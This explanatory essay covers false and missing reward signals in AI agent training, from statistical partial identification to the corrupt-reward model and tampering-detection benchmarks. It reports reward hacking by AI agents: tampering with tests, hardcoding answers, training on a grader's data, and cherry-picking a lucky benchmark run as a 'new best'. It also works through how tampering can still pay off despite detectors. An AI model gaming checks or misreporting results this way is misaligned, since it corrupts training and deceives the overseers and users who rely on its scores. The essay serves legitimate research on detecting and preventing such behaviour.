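Knowing the direction of the errors halves the range of possible true rates. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) uses this kind of assumption. If a true 0 never appears as a 1, the recorded share of 1s is the lowest possible true share. An agent usually has a reason to make failures appear as successes but not the reverse, so the recorded success rate is the highest possible true rate.

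Assuming that errors are unrelated to the true reward also narrows the range. Economists call this assumption contaminated sampling. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) contrasts it with corrupted sampling, where errors can depend on the true values. An agent that tampers only when it is about to fail produces corrupted data, much as B's stalling produces rewards that are missing not at random.

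All these ranges for false scores depend on a value of e that the trainer has to assume. Horowitz and Manski quote a statistics textbook that puts gross errors at 1% to 10% of routine data. That figure is a poor guide for an agent in training, since models that learned to exit early or hardcode answers did so on nearly every attempt. The trainer can't use the records to correct a bad guess either. Horowitz and Manski point out that an analyst who knows only an upper limit on the error rate can never rule out that every record is right.

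False scores also require broader follow-up scoring than missing ones, because the trainer has to sample from all attempts rather than only those without a score. If 2% of all scores are false, a random sample of 40 attempts will contain no false scores about 45% of the time.

The difference between gaps and false values can be greater for rewards with no upper limit, such as the speed of a program. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways a share of the data can go wrong. Under "arbitrary" contamination, the affected cases can come from any distribution. Under "realisable" contamination, every recorded value is genuine, but its chance of being recorded can depend on the value. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) notes that the realisable model can describe any missingness mechanism.

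Suppose 1% of cases are contaminated, the rest are complete, and the analyst knows only that the rewards have a finite variance. Ignoring constant factors and sampling error, the worst-case error in the average is about a tenth of a standard deviation under arbitrary contamination and a hundredth under realisable contamination. Arbitrary contamination makes estimation hopeless once it affects half the cases. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* (2025) explains that the two halves could come from different models, with no way to tell which is genuine.

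Ma and colleagues prove that an estimate can approach the true average of a normal distribution under realisable contamination, even as the contaminated share slowly approaches 100%. This works because the analyst knows the distribution's shape. A reward of 0 or 1 has no such shape, so B's success rate could still be anywhere from 48% to 88%.

### How gaps and false scores turn into each other

A pipeline can turn a missing score into a false one by recording it as a pass, for example when an agent exits before the tests run. If the trainer detects a false score and discards the attempt, that score becomes missing data.

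Suppose B stops stalling and instead tampers with the tests so that they pass on the 400 attempts that used to go unscored. It now has 880 recorded successes out of 1,000. A perfect detector then finds all 400 attempts, and the trainer discards them. That leaves 480 successes out of 600, or 80%, the same rate B had when it stalled, so B has still kept failures out of its score even though all the tampering was detected.

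Let d be the chance that the detector catches an instance of tampering, and v the value the trainer gives to a caught attempt. On a task the agent would fail, tampering earns an expected

(1 − d) + d × v

while failing honestly earns 0. Discarding an attempt affects the update much as giving it the average recorded reward would. If that average is 0.8 and d is 0.9, tampering earns 0.1 + 0.72 = 0.82. Counting caught attempts as failures reduces this to 0.1, and removing the incentive completely takes a small penalty, with v at −0.11 or lower. If the detector catches only half the cases, v has to be −1.

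If the detector flags honest attempts, penalties also discourage unusual solutions that look suspicious. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, describe flagging suspicious training signals so that people can investigate or discard them. Investigating a signal can recover the true reward, while discarding it gives the agent a new way to get rid of a bad score.

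According to the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic excluded every trial with a validation problem from the final scores on research tasks. People also reviewed every trial that achieved the maximum score. In one task, the model moved the relevant computation outside the part of the program that the evaluation timed. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained a forecasting model on it. The exclusions gave the model no training incentive because these were evaluations, but they could still raise its average score if it tended to cheat on trials where it would otherwise have done badly.

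### The corrupt-reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, build false rewards into the standard model of reinforcement learning. Each state s has a true reward R(s) and a corruption function C_s, which determines what the agent sees:

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

In one example, a household robot's reward sensor shorts out in the shower and shows the maximum reading. The corruption function for the shower therefore returns 1 regardless of the true reward. The robot is supposed to maximize the true reward, R, but it learns only from the observed reward, R̂.

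They prove that this is impossible in general. If any true rewards and any corruption functions are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst policy's. The proof pairs each environment with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function reverses the change before the agent sees the reading. The agent gets the same readings in both environments, so it behaves the same way, and its two true rewards add up to 1 at every step.

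Suppose the reading is 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and the robot has 100 steps. The readings could be correct or exactly reversed. If the robot spends x steps in the shower, it loses 100 − x points in the first case and x in the second, so it loses at least 50 in one of them. The worst policy loses 100.

To get further, Everitt and colleagues assume limited corruption, meaning that the designers guarantee correct readings in certain "safe" states and at most q of the other states are corrupt. They considered a different assumption, that every reading is close to the truth, but their own examples violate it. In the shower example, the reading can be 1 when the true reward is 0.

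An agent that sees only the reward of the state it is in can fail even when corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states where such an agent does almost as badly as possible, even though it treats readings only as evidence about the true reward. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best. If that state is corrupt, no other reading contradicts the false one.

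### Several independent sources

The robot could avoid this problem if it could learn the shower's reward from somewhere else, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* calls this decoupled feedback. If at most q states give wrong readings, an agent can learn all the true rewards when it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. With q = 2, five states are enough, because at least three of the five readings will agree on the correct value.

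Everitt and colleagues conclude that agents with several kinds of evidence are likely to be the safest. Careful human evaluations can come from a lab where the designers have ruled out corruption, and stories can describe the value of situations far from the agent's current one. Watching a person's actions is less reliable because they mostly give information about states the agent could soon reach.

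A trainer can apply the same idea to a coding agent by running several checks on each attempt, but taking a majority vote helps only if the checks fail independently. Suppose the agent can fool each of five checks 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, it fools a majority less than 1% of the time. If one altered software library fools all five together, the agent still fools a majority 10% of the time, and the checks always agree. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that, without further assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every source is corrupt in a consistent way.

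When extra sources aren't available, they suggest quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the states with high readings instead of seeking the highest. Suppose at least a tenth of all states have readings of 0.9 or more, and at most one in 100 is corrupt. Then at least nine in ten of the high readings are genuine, so a random choice among them has an expected true reward of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that seeks the maximum could end up in a corrupt state every time.

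### How the assumptions compare

The monitored model of Parisi and colleagues allows missing rewards but not false ones, because it requires a truthful monitor. In the basic corrupt-reward model, the agent always gets a reading, but the reading may be false. With decoupled feedback, a reading can also be blank.

| | Missing rewards | False rewards |
|---|---|---|
| How common the problem is | The trainer can count the gaps | The trainer has to assume a limit, such as e or q |
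| What allows correction from the records | Scored and unscored attempts with the same records have similar rewards | Enough sources are correct to outvote the others |
| What the data must cover | Every kind of attempt has some chance of a score | Every kind of attempt has a safe source or enough other sources |
| What to check afterwards | A random sample of the gaps | A random sample of all attempts |

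In both theories, the difficulty is that two different explanations produce identical records. With missing rewards, the explanations differ only about the attempts whose rewards are missing, but with false rewards they can differ about every attempt. A trainer facing false rewards therefore needs some scores that are certain to be right, or a limit on how many are wrong.

### Benchmarks for detecting tampering

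A detector of false scores could use the agent's actions or activity inside the model. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed finding the normal reason readings look good when there is no tampering, then checking whether that reason also explains a new reading.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing such ideas. Each example has a true outcome and several yes-or-no measurements of it. In the "trusted" examples, which are easy to understand, the measurements always match the outcome. In the "untrusted" ones, all the measurements can be positive when the true outcome is negative. The detector must separate these fake positives from real ones without seeing the true outcome of any untrusted example.

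In the best-known design, short Python programs describe a robber and a protector acting on a vault that holds a diamond. The three measurements are the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one fake positive, the robber has taken the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness and two altered functions keep all three readings positive.

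| Dataset | Measurements | How the best techniques did |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Much better than simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | An auditor's checks of the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Better than baselines, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Better than baselines, but well short of a detector trained on the true outcomes |
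| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 tests | No real improvement on baselines |

Roger and colleagues describe the diamond results inconsistently. They write in one place that no technique came close to a detector trained on the true outcomes, and in another that four techniques nearly matched it.

One of the more successful techniques uses signs of failed tampering. If one of three measurements indicates a diamond and the other two don't, something has probably interfered with them. Researchers can train a classifier to recognize such cases from the model's internal activations, then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree. This requires several measurements and an agent that sometimes fails to alter all of them. In the text and function datasets, failed attempts leave no strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues consider unrealistic.

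The experiments used language models with at most 7 billion parameters, and nobody trained an agent to evade the detectors. Later work on related problems had mixed results. The research group EleutherAI trained models to answer accurately for one named user and by an unreliable rule for another, then tried to use the models' internal activity to distinguish the two modes. A simple method scored an average of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the group switched from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, performance was much worse on non-arithmetic tasks. Johnston and colleagues then tried many more detectors and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

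Reviewing an agent's actions has worked better for detecting obvious cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems where they could easily hardcode answers or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly on some problems. In 2026, Anthropic described a model that had become so focused on reward that it would tamper with its own reward function.

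*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting exploits whose use a program can verify. The trainer can count e for those exploits, but still has to guess how often the agent uses exploits that nobody planted.

### When a helpful assistant withholds information

Even though tampering is hard to detect, a trainer would be wrong to treat every avoidable gap as a sign of bad intent. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person it helps can still have reason to hide information.

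In one example, a person wants to install one of ten listed versions of some software. Only some versions are available, and only some of those work with the person's other programs. The assistant knows which ones work but can't send a message. Its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that the person picks a good one. In every optimal pair of strategies for this game, the assistant hides something.

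They identify two other reasons.

- **Learning what the person wants.** An assistant might disguise one option as another to see which the person would choose, if the person never reveals this preference otherwise.
- **Making a decision easier.** A person chooses between two command settings, one of them useless and the other worth either 1 or 7. A short summary gives only the better setting, while the full manual also gives its value. In their model of human error, people make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With one level of error, the person earns an average of about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

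An assistant with the right goals can also reveal information. In another example, it turns error logging back on before installing software so that the person will know whether the installation worked. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human approval, which can reward a model for hiding error messages.

A person who inferred from the gaps that the hidden software versions were bad choices would be right, but would be wrong to infer that the assistant was dishonest. A trainer can likewise count B's unscored attempts as failures without concluding that B meant to hide them. Emmons and colleagues also prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about what is missing, just as a trainer who knew B's missingness mechanism could correct for it.

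The assistant in the first example no longer needs to hide anything if it can send messages freely. This suggests giving an agent a place to explain why a score will be missing, which would make an unexplained gap more suspicious. But the proofs assume that the assistant shares the person's goals. An agent that doesn't could use the same channel to make excuses, so the trainer would still need to check a sample of the explanations.

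### Repeating a measurement and keeping the best

An agent can also mislead a trainer using only genuine readings. Suppose a program's speed varies randomly from run to run and is normally distributed. The best of eight runs will, on average, be about 1.4 standard deviations faster than the mean, even though the program hasn't changed. If the agent reports only that run, the other seven readings are missing because they were worse. The trainer may not know they exist, so their absence is as hard to detect as a false score.

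Repetition has a similar effect on tests that pass or fail unpredictably. A program that passes 30% of the time has a 94% chance of passing at least once in eight tries. A trainer can safely rerun a grader after a random server fault, because the fault has nothing to do with the result. Rerunning it only when the program fails inflates the score, because only failures get another try.

The Claude Mythos Preview system card describes a case of this. After optimizing some code that a user wanted to run faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code. In its notes, the model reported a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST". Anthropic describes that run as roughly two standard deviations from the norm. If the timings were independent and normally distributed, the chance of at least one run that fast in 160 would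 be about 97%.

The model's reasoning included the line "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low", and its notes described the result as a lucky measurement. The user could not have learned this from the "best" figure alone. The model was working on a user's task, not for a training reward, and it didn't alter the timer or conceal the median in its notes. But if a trainer had rewarded the best recorded time, the extra runs would have earned reward as if they had improved the code.

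If the trainer has all 160 readings, taking their median removes most of the problem. If the trainer has only the best one, they could subtract the expected effect of luck, but they would need to know how many runs there were and how much the readings varied. A simpler approach is to fix the number of runs in advance, or to let the agent choose its final program and then time that program again on a machine the agent doesn't control.
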